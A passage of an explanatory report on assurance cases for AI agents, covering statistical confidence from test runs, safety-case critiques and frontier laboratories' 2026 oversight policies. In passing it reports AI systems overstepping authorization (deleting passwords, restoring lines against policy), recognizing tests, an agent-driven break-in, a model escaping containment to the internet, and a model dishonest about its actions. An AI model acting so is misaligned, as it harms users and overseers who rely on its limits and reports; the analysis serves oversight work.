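In Zabolotnii's experiments, the gates first let through 7 of 24 code changes that should have gone to a reviewer. He revised a detector, ran it on the same cases, and it let through none. Then a different company's AI model, which had seen neither the gates nor the earlier cases, wrote a new set of cases. The gates missed 16 of the 62 harmful changes in it that they were meant to catch, or about a quarter. Zabolotnii reports all three results. An assurance case that included only the second would have seemed very persuasive, even though the perfect score was little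 evidence of how the gates would perform on new cases.

The usual reply is that thresholds and every change to them must be recorded. The contract's evidence schema does part of this by storing the version of the rules with each step. It also lets a team skip a gate as not applicable only if the policy records the reason. For the refund agent, an entry might show that on 12 May the payments manager raised the weekly threshold from 10 to 15, why she did so, and which weeks' results she had already seen. Forbidding changes would be worse, because some thresholds turn out to be badly chosen, and a team that could never correct one would set it generously at the start.

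A record makes an adjustment visible but does not prevent it, so the shop needs more rules. A new threshold should apply only to later weeks, and a week that breached the old one should still count as a breach. The shop should keep reporting the old measure for a month or two, so that anyone can see whether the agent improved or the standard was loosened. The payments team should not be able to change the overall loss limit on its own.

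Someone outside the team has to read these entries. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. At a small company, the accountant could do this, because someone who doesn't understand language models can still ask why the threshold went up in the same week that the agent breached it.

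## How much confidence a case can justify

The shop based its weekly alarm threshold on 200 trial conversations without a failure, which could not rule out a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent. Any claim about what an agent will do next month has the same limitation, because the evidence is a sample of the agent's behaviour, and the failure rate can be above zero even if the sample contains no failures.

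### What a clean record is worth

The calculation for the gateway's test emails can be turned into a general bound. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with the same probability p on every run, and the runs are independent. Setting the chance of n clean runs to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

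The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Violations at that rate in 10,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3 |

A thousand runs without a violation put the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate at about 0.3 per cent, which is compatible with 30 unapproved emails in the next 10,000 runs. The true rate may well be much lower. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above 0.3 per cent, fewer than one team in 20 would complete 1,000 runs without seeing a violation. A single violation in the 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent. If the team then edits the agent's instructions, it has a different agent, and strictly the count starts again from zero.

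The bound matters when the firm uses results from March, or from a trial, to promise something about April. It doesn't affect the auditor's verdict on the March emails, because the auditor checks every email in the gateway's log instead of a sample.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

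Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a similar requirement in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

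Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold, from 289 to 1,054 units, but this took nearly 12 times as much total testing, 74,364 units instead of 6,380. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

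Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result concerns a system that has not failed at all. If testers start with no idea of the failure rate and treat every rate as equally likely, then after t₀ hours without a failure:

chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure for some time therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, an agent that has sent 1,000 emails without a violation has only about a 9 per cent chance of sending the next 10,000 without one. This estimate is pessimistic if people know something else about the agent, such as how its controls work. Littlewood and Strigini consider design arguments, good engineering practice and combinations of evidence, and conclude that these help but don't provide enough evidence of ultra-high reliability in complex software. According to *Software Reliability and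 the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Most agents can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion hours. Suppose a firm's agent sends 50,000 emails a month, and the firm can accept one unapproved email a year. That rate is one in 600,000 emails, and supporting it takes 1.8 million test runs without a failure. If each run lasts a minute, 100 copies of the agent could finish in under two weeks. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can work when a system receives inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests, although someone must still check whether each output was correct. For many agents, computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle than creating that many realistic tests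 and checking the results.

### Assumptions that agents break

The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent, and agent tests often repeat the same few tasks. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's support agent, which attempted each of 114 tasks four times. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message. If all 456 runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 0.66 per cent, but if only the tasks are independent, the bound is 2.6 per cent. If a team runs 20 scripted conversations 50 times each and sees no failures in the 1,000 runs, the bound could be as high as 14 per cent.

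Failures can also cluster in use. One misleading sentence in a shared document might cause the agent to send 200 emails to the wrong address in an afternoon. This could harm the firm even if the average failure rate for the year stayed within the bound.

A more serious problem is that tests may not resemble use. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents do more than the user asked, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords during a routine tidy-up. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 did more than asked in none of 76 test scenarios when the request stated what the user had authorized. The usual calculation puts the failure rate below 3.9 per cent. Removing only that statement raised the rate to 17.1 per cent.

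Real users rarely list what an agent may not touch, so the clean result came from the less realistic test. The size of the jump is less certain, because Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand. When they also randomly varied other features of the scenarios, stating these limits made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points. Even so, statistics that were correct under the test conditions were badly wrong for the same agent without one paragraph of its instructions.

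The bound also assumes that testers notice every violation. If their check catches a share d of violations, the calculation becomes:

p ≤ 3 ÷ (n × d)

In 30 of Huang's 456 runs, the agent violated company policy by restoring a customer's phone line after reading that the contract had ended. The benchmark's own scoring passed 22 of these runs because it was based on the outcome, not the agent's steps. A check that caught only 8 of 30 violations would raise the bound almost fourfold.

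Finally, the failure rate has to stay constant. People who discover that a particular wording gets a refund out of the agent will use it again and tell their friends, which raises the rate. A model that recognizes tests, as discussed under hidden objectives, would also break the assumption, and running more tests would not fix the problem.

### Evidence from another deployment

In Huang's framework, a deployment consists of the model, its prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment. Changing any of them creates a new deployment, and evidence from the old one counts for the new one only if a separate argument shows that it carries over. Suppliers will often have more test results than their customers, but a customer needs such an argument to use results from a different deployment.

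Huang replayed the recorded runs through a gate, software that blocks requests to restore a phone line once the agent has seen that the contract has ended. The gate rejected all 30 forbidden requests. The claim that the agent never restores such a line is false without the gate, but holds without exception with it, provided every request passes through the gate and the software keeps a record of what the agent has read.

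The evidence about the other 19 rules also applies only to the ungated agent. Nobody ran the agent with the gate on, so nobody knows what it does after the gate refuses an action. It might apologise to the customer or look for another way to restore the line. Adding a safeguard can therefore leave a team with less evidence about its agent than it had before, even though the agent is probably safer.

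Taken literally, the rule would require a team to discard thousands of test results after even a small change, such as correcting a comma in the prompt. A sensible team would write down why the old results should still apply and test that reason, for instance by rerunning a random sample. But the same model can behave very differently in different deployments. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its instructions in 1.1 per cent of runs in one harness, OpenHands, and in 27.7 per cent in Claude Code. OpenHands asks the user before continuing, and the tests ran with permission checks switched off, so the second figure does not describe Claude Code with those checks on. The difference still shows that a model's safety score is weak evidence about the safety of an agent built from it.

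A safeguard may not carry over to another model either. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) has three copies of a model play a game in which they must contribute enough to a shared fund or lose a player, and compares five rules for choosing who is removed. Under the rule that removes the richest player, groups of Gemini 3 Pro lost 9 per cent of their members on average, their best result under any rule. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 58 per cent, their worst. This is a stylised game, not a business deployment, but a company that chose this rule after testing it with Gemini 3 Pro and then switched to Claude Haiku 4.5 would be using the worst of the five rules for its new model.

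### When several results share one flaw

A team that cannot get enough evidence from one source may add more sources. Two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of violations will together miss 1 per cent. If both tend to miss the same violations, they may still miss 10 per cent together, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

Huang treats two sources of evidence that share labels as one, and the data contain an example. The benchmark's scoring failed 231 of the 456 runs, and a separate monitor for early warning signs flagged 161 of those. Two unrelated methods with the same totals would have agreed on about 93. The larger overlap is not independent confirmation, because Huang had trained the monitor on the benchmark's own verdicts. The monitor detected none of the 30 runs with a forbidden restoration. Huang also wrote a second program to check the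 20 rules, and it agreed with the first on all 9,120 judgements. This agreement shows that the code was right, but not that anyone had interpreted the policy correctly.

Some shared flaws are harder to spot. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about how an agent's steps depend on each other helps to identify failed coding runs. This information seemed to raise the detection score by 0.147, on a scale from 0 to 1. But failed runs in that dataset were also shorter, and with proper control for length, the difference was −0.005, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Two detectors that both rely on length would agree with each other and fail together on a dataset where failed runs are long.

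CatchBench is also the source of the over-privilege scores behind one of the six common claims. These are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real problems found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Flagging everything gives a recall of 1, so its score of 0.601 implies a precision of about 43 per cent. It does well because unnecessary permissions are common in the data. The combined detector, which scored 0.654, finds 91 per cent of them, and about half its alarms are correct. The scores by source come from a rerun that Zhao and colleagues published:

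| Source of configurations | How somebody decided which permissions were unnecessary | Flag everything | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Two AI models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Two AI models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | Two AI models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| injecagent | Researchers relabelled lists of tools | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| sweagent | The agent did not use them in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
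| synthetic | Researchers added them deliberately | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All six | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The bottom row alone would tell a buyer almost nothing about how the detector would perform on their own agents. On two of the six sources, the detector does slightly worse than flagging every permission. Its highest score, 0.961, is on the source where the order of the tools reveals the answer. Its lowest score, 0.411, is arguably its best result, because few permissions in that source are unnecessary and flagging all of them scores only 0.154.

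The labels are a shared weakness too. Two AI models labelled the permissions in 661 of the 1,187 configurations, and a permission counted as unnecessary only when both agreed. If either model were then tested against these labels, it would find every permission labelled unnecessary, because it had already marked each one itself. The researchers therefore tested a third model, but they warn that models from different companies may also share preferences.

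Confidence in several claims together is usually lower than confidence in each one. If ten claims each have a failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3 per cent, whether or not the failures are related. But if the team is 95 per cent confident in each bound, it can guarantee only 50 per cent confidence in all ten, because the ten 5 per cent doubts add up. To have 95 per cent confidence in the total, the team needs 99.5 per cent confidence in each bound, which takes about 1,770 runs without a failure per claim instead of 1,000.

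### Judging the whole argument

Sampling formulas cannot show whether the claims in a case are the right ones or whether they support the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) addresses this with three requirements. Each piece of evidence must pass a threshold of credibility, every step of reasoning must be deductive, and the search for defeaters must be thorough enough to persuade the people affected that no new information would overturn the case.

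For the first requirement, they suggest a confirmation measure, which shows how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim over its opposite. One common version is the logarithm of this ratio:

chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false

Suppose an agent's log passes a format check 95 per cent of the time when it is complete and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't. The ratio of these rates is 1.06, so a pass is very weak evidence that the log is complete. If a complete log matches the mail gateway's record 95 per cent of the time and an incomplete one matches it 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 19, so a match is much stronger evidence. These numbers are invented, and in practice people have to estimate them, but even rough estimates show which check is more worth paying for.

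The demand for deductive steps is stricter than Rushby's position in 2015, when he expected real cases to contain some inductive ones. It does not remove the uncertainty. An argument from 200 clean trials to a claim about real customers now needs an explicit premise that the invented customers resemble the real ones, and reviewers can challenge that premise directly. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls such premises side claims.

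Bloomfield and Rushby judge the result from three perspectives. The positive one asks whether the argument is sound, the negative one looks for reasons it might be wrong, and the residual one considers the doubts that remain and whether somebody should accept them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists their three kinds of residual doubt and adds a fourth, about the outside world. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

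- Deductiveness doubt, about gaps in the logic: the case shows that each refund is within the limit and concludes that total losses are acceptable, but leaves out how many refunds one customer can get.
- Evidential doubt, about the quality of the evidence: there were only 200 trial conversations.
- Interior doubt, about a step that is valid in form but unsound in this setting: the case treats a click from a staff account as a staff decision, although the agent can use the same browser.
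- Contextual doubt, about things outside the developer's control: the payment provider may change its service.

A good section on residual doubts would probably be more useful to an owner than the rest of the case, because it describes what the owner is being asked to accept. Assurance 2.0 still requires someone to choose the threshold and judge when the search for doubts has gone on long enough. A team that is short of time will tend to end the search early.

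### Can confidence be a number?

Many researchers have tried to reduce confidence in an assurance case to a single measurement, though Bloomfield and Rushby think this cannot be done. Some use Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities according to how claims depend on each other. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps separate track of belief, disbelief and ignorance. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein use a simpler method, which counts the doubts removed. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this method does not define how much removing a doubt should raise confidence.

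Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually supported a technique with one worked example that gave a plausible answer, and hardly ever with an experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway then altered the examples slightly and showed that each technique could give an implausible result.

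Averaging and multiplying confidence figures can both give misleading results. Suppose a case covers 20 hazards, and the team is 99 per cent confident that it has dealt with 19 of them but has no evidence about the last, which could kill someone. If that hazard counts as zero, averaging gives an overall confidence of 94 per cent, which almost hides the gap. Multiplying gives zero, which is at least a warning. But multiplying also makes the result depend on how finely the claims are divided. If the team is 99 per cent confident about all 20 hazards, multiplying gives 82 per cent. If a careful author then splits each claim into five smaller ones and rates each at 99 per cent, the result falls to 37 per cent, although the system has not changed.

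Someone who uses a number from one of these techniques to decide whether to release an agent needs evidence that the technique works, and a plausible example is very weak evidence. Defenders can fairly reply that people form a level of confidence anyway, that a number at least exposes it to criticism, and that a counterexample doesn't show how often a technique fails. Graydon and Holloway themselves ask for further validation and do not rule the techniques out. Until there is better evidence, numbers should appear only at the bottom of the argument, to report the failures counted in a stated number of runs.

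Expert judgement also enters at that level. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the observation that people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. A short calculation shows why the leftover doubt matters. Suppose a manager is 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 0.3 per cent and, in the worst case, knows nothing about the other 5 per cent. The chance that the next email breaks the rule is then at most:

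0.95 × 0.003 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.053

Nearly all of this 5.3 per cent comes from the doubt rather than the measured rate. This is an extreme case, since an agent that always failed would not have passed 1,000 tests. But an agent might fail every time if its supplier has replaced the model since those tests, and running more tests on the old version would not reduce that risk. The firm would do better to check whether the model has been replaced.

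### The case against assurance cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, and that a careful one would have prevented the loss. Most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not stop this.

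The Nimrod safety case was worse than useless because it gave people a reason to stop worrying about a fire risk that had been in the aircraft for decades. They could cite the case whenever someone asked whether the aircraft was safe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter, proportionate to the risk, and written with the people who operate the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety. Applied properly, the method would arguably have exposed the problem, because anybody can count open hazards, but a method that depends on honest and careful use needs some protection against misuse. Suppliers of agents will face the same pressures as BAE Systems. A company whose agent has run for a year without complaint will be strongly tempted to assume that it is safe and write the case to fit. Fixing the decision rule in advance,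 and reporting "undecidable" when a record is missing, makes that harder. Even these measures would have helped with the Nimrod only if somebody at the customer had read the list of open hazards.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and overlook the rest. In hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could cause an accident. An engineer who has spent a year building an argument for safety is badly placed to notice that it is wrong. If Leveson is right, a well-written case could be more dangerous than a poor one, because a reviewer who reads a fluent argument may come to share the engineer's mistake.

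Supporters of Assurance 2.0 answer that an active search for defeaters reduces this bias. The team writing a case also writes counterclaims, and sometimes a whole counter-case, and records how it dealt with them. This improves on the kind of case that Leveson criticises and brings the method closer to hazard analysis. However, a team can search for doubts as half-heartedly as it searches for hazards, and it will tend to think of the doubts it can answer. Zabolotnii's revised gates, for example, did much better on his own cases than on an outsider's. The search should therefore include somebody who gains from finding a problem, or at least somebody who did not build the agent.

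Leveson also complained that most writing about safety cases gives opinions or instructions, with very little evidence that safety cases work. NASA later sponsored two studies by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015) surveyed how industries use assurance cases. For *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), they reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and set out the evidence for and against each. This careful approach can show why practitioners value assurance cases, but interviews and published accounts cannot show that the method reduces accidents. The fall in British offshore accidents after Piper Alpha cannot show this either.

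The usual response to the lack of proof that assurance cases work is that the alternatives are no better supported. For example, DO-178B, an earlier version of the aviation software guidelines, required an expensive form of test coverage whose benefits studies had not confirmed. Good evidence would also be hard to get. If assurance cases halved the rate of some serious accident, researchers comparing two equal groups of sites would need to observe about 70 accidents to have a good chance of detecting the difference. These points excuse the lack of proof, but they are not a reason to believe that the method works. A company with a limited budget can reasonably ask whether the money would be better spent on extra testing or a simpler agent.

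Researchers could get better evidence about assurance cases from agents than from oil platforms, because agents are easy to copy and can fail safely in a sandbox. They could give 40 teams the same refund agent with the same ten planted faults, ask half of them to write an assurance case and half to spend the same hours on a checklist and ordinary testing, and count how many faults each group finds. They should also record how confident each team is at the end that no faults remain. If the teams with assurance cases find no more faults but are more confident, the result would support Leveson's criticism.

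## What AI laboratories and auditors do now

The companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models, adopted safety cases much later than the nuclear and oil industries did, and largely voluntarily. Their task is harder than the shop's because they must make safety cases for models that are still in training and whose abilities nobody has fully measured. The companies also hold nearly all the evidence.

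### From proposals to company policy

Two groups of researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, it would behave well even though it could cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. This proposal leaves out companies that build products on somebody else's model, so it would not require a safety case from the shop with the refund agent.

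Company policies were vague about who would check such an explanation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared three policies in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development but stated only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

By 2025 Anthropic had promised something close to a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of three companies, quotes its commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy containing this commitment around risk reports and safety roadmaps. Google DeepMind planned for internal councils to review a response plan once a model reached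 an alert threshold.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before deploying it. For a model with "Critical" capabilities, this requirement also applies during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

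OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how these practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. It applies to OpenAI's released models, and to models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

In early 2026, METR assessed whole companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how the developers used and monitored AI. This let outsiders examine models that no customer had used. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

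### What investigators could reconstruct in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face tested a frontier developer's records under real conditions. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit later investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they were first given two days on site and then invited back, for a total of six days. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan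 Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that the analysis these agents produced was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

In this case the records existed, but there were far too many for three people to read. A log can meet every threshold in Nian and colleagues' definition of auditability and still be too long for an investigator to read. A developer that expects to run a thousand agents at once should therefore plan how to search their records, and test the plan on a planted incident, before a real one occurs.

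OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model. When it replayed a small set of these episodes with newer safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

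Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs and was holding back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment". On 20 September a model in training obtained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The shop planned a similar response to a single unapproved payment.

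A week later OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Auditors should not accept such an agent's summary of its own work as a record, even if the summary is signed and stored securely.

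### The September guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which software scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model towards higher scores. OpenAI had already restarted its largest run a month before it published these guidelines.

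The technical part of the case covers three subjects. On alignment, the team has to show how it reduced the chance of teaching the model bad habits, for example by finding tasks in which cheating earns a high score. On containment, it has to show that the model cannot leave its test environment, and on monitoring, that somebody would notice known kinds of misbehaviour. The fullest press account of the rest is *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) of the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. Put in order of time, the duties are these:

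| When | What the training team or company must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run starts or continues | Write the safety case, and answer a "dissent report" by a colleague who has looked for holes in it | The research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run |
| During the run | Acknowledge priority alerts within a time limit, or the run pauses automatically | The person on call |
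| While the case is in force | Open the documents to scrutiny, with enough access to verify them | The board's safety committee and auditors |
| When a new problem may invalidate the case | Start the plan for pausing every affected run | The teams running them |
| After a serious incident | Publish the findings and the improvements, and warn affected third parties as soon as possible | The public and the third parties |

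Two of the duties concern records. OpenAI wants to store its agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, such as write-once storage, and to be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* gives generating training data and grading other models as examples of such uses. Tracing them is a good idea that the older safety literature had little reason to consider, because a faulty motor is not used to build the next press. A model that grades its successor could pass on a fault, and the successor's safety case would then rest on bad evidence.

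The dissent report applies the search for defeaters to training. A colleague writing it would know the system well but probably share the team's assumptions, so an outsider might find more, as happened with Zabolotnii's gates. OpenAI would also make the senior leaders of a run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but it might also lead them to prefer a dissenter who would criticize it only mildly.

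Three senior people may each veto a run, but they decide by judgement rather than by a set rule, and all of them work for the company that wants the model. An offshore operator, by contrast, needs acceptance from an outside regulator, HSE, before it can start. Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power is not confined to a single level of management.

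The Indian Express notes OpenAI's caveat that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by employees or customers. Above all, Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. He is right about attempts, because nine blocked escapes are a warning that a tenth might succeed. He would also count intent, which is much harder to record.

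He also worries about the habit of listing risks and dealing with each in turn, because it relies on the list being complete. The case for the factory press relies on this too, but there it is a fair assumption after a century of accidents with presses.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" instead of a present requirement because it doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this difficulty to the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, so the old hazard list and test results may not cover it.

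Nobody can show that a company has breached a commitment it states only as an aspiration. The more useful parts of OpenAI's plans are small and mechanical. In August, it told its teams to pause suspicious activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In November, it said that it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. An auditor could show either statement to be false by checking the alert log and timing the response to a stop command, provided somebody other than the training team keeps the log.

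### A review at every stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers some of what the September text leaves out. It describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced, and it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What happens | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains and tests the model with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring, because the model's alignment is less certain |
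| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work, and may connect it to the internet, company messages and code | Increasingly alignment and controls around the model, with live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organizations outside OpenAI use it | Alignment and controls around the model |

At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The same model therefore needs a new argument when it gets access to employees' messages.

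Across the stages in the table, however, the evidence becomes harder to judge just as more people are exposed to the model. At the research stage, the main claim is that the model cannot reach the internet. A tester can try to disprove this, and OpenAI says it keeps doing so with its strongest models. As access widens, the argument relies more on how the model tends to behave, and it is unknown how much weight behavioural tests deserve if the model might be hiding something. By then OpenAI has tested and watched the model for longer, and it continues to monitor all internal deployments that use tools, but months of clean behaviour are still only a sample of how the model might behave.

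The November text is also vague about who decides. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. An assurance case needs to state which decisions must go to these bodies, and it should name the record that would show a review took place.

### Four outside assessors

The day after OpenAI published the September guidelines, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued that external evaluators needed to work inside the laboratories and asked for the same access as an employee. Evaluators had usually received a model's final checkpoint, the saved copy that the company is about to release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release, and that many depend on the company's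 procedures as much as on the model. It adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organizations:

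| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, records of training and evaluation, and monitoring records for that run |
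| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and the safety case documents |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

OpenAI's terms with METR and Goodfire differ a good deal. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

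UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorized, though it can suggest names.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo can publish information it learns from an OpenAI employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to describe these limits as essential.

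Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce controls its own report, apart from redactions, and the full findings go to the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Transluce has access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it may not publish anything about such models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise in internal use, this restriction keeps the public from learning about the models that pose them.

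Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is the best term in any of the four agreements because it shows which records were missing from the assessment and who withheld them, as the verdict "undecidable" does for a claim.

### Does this amount to employee-level access?

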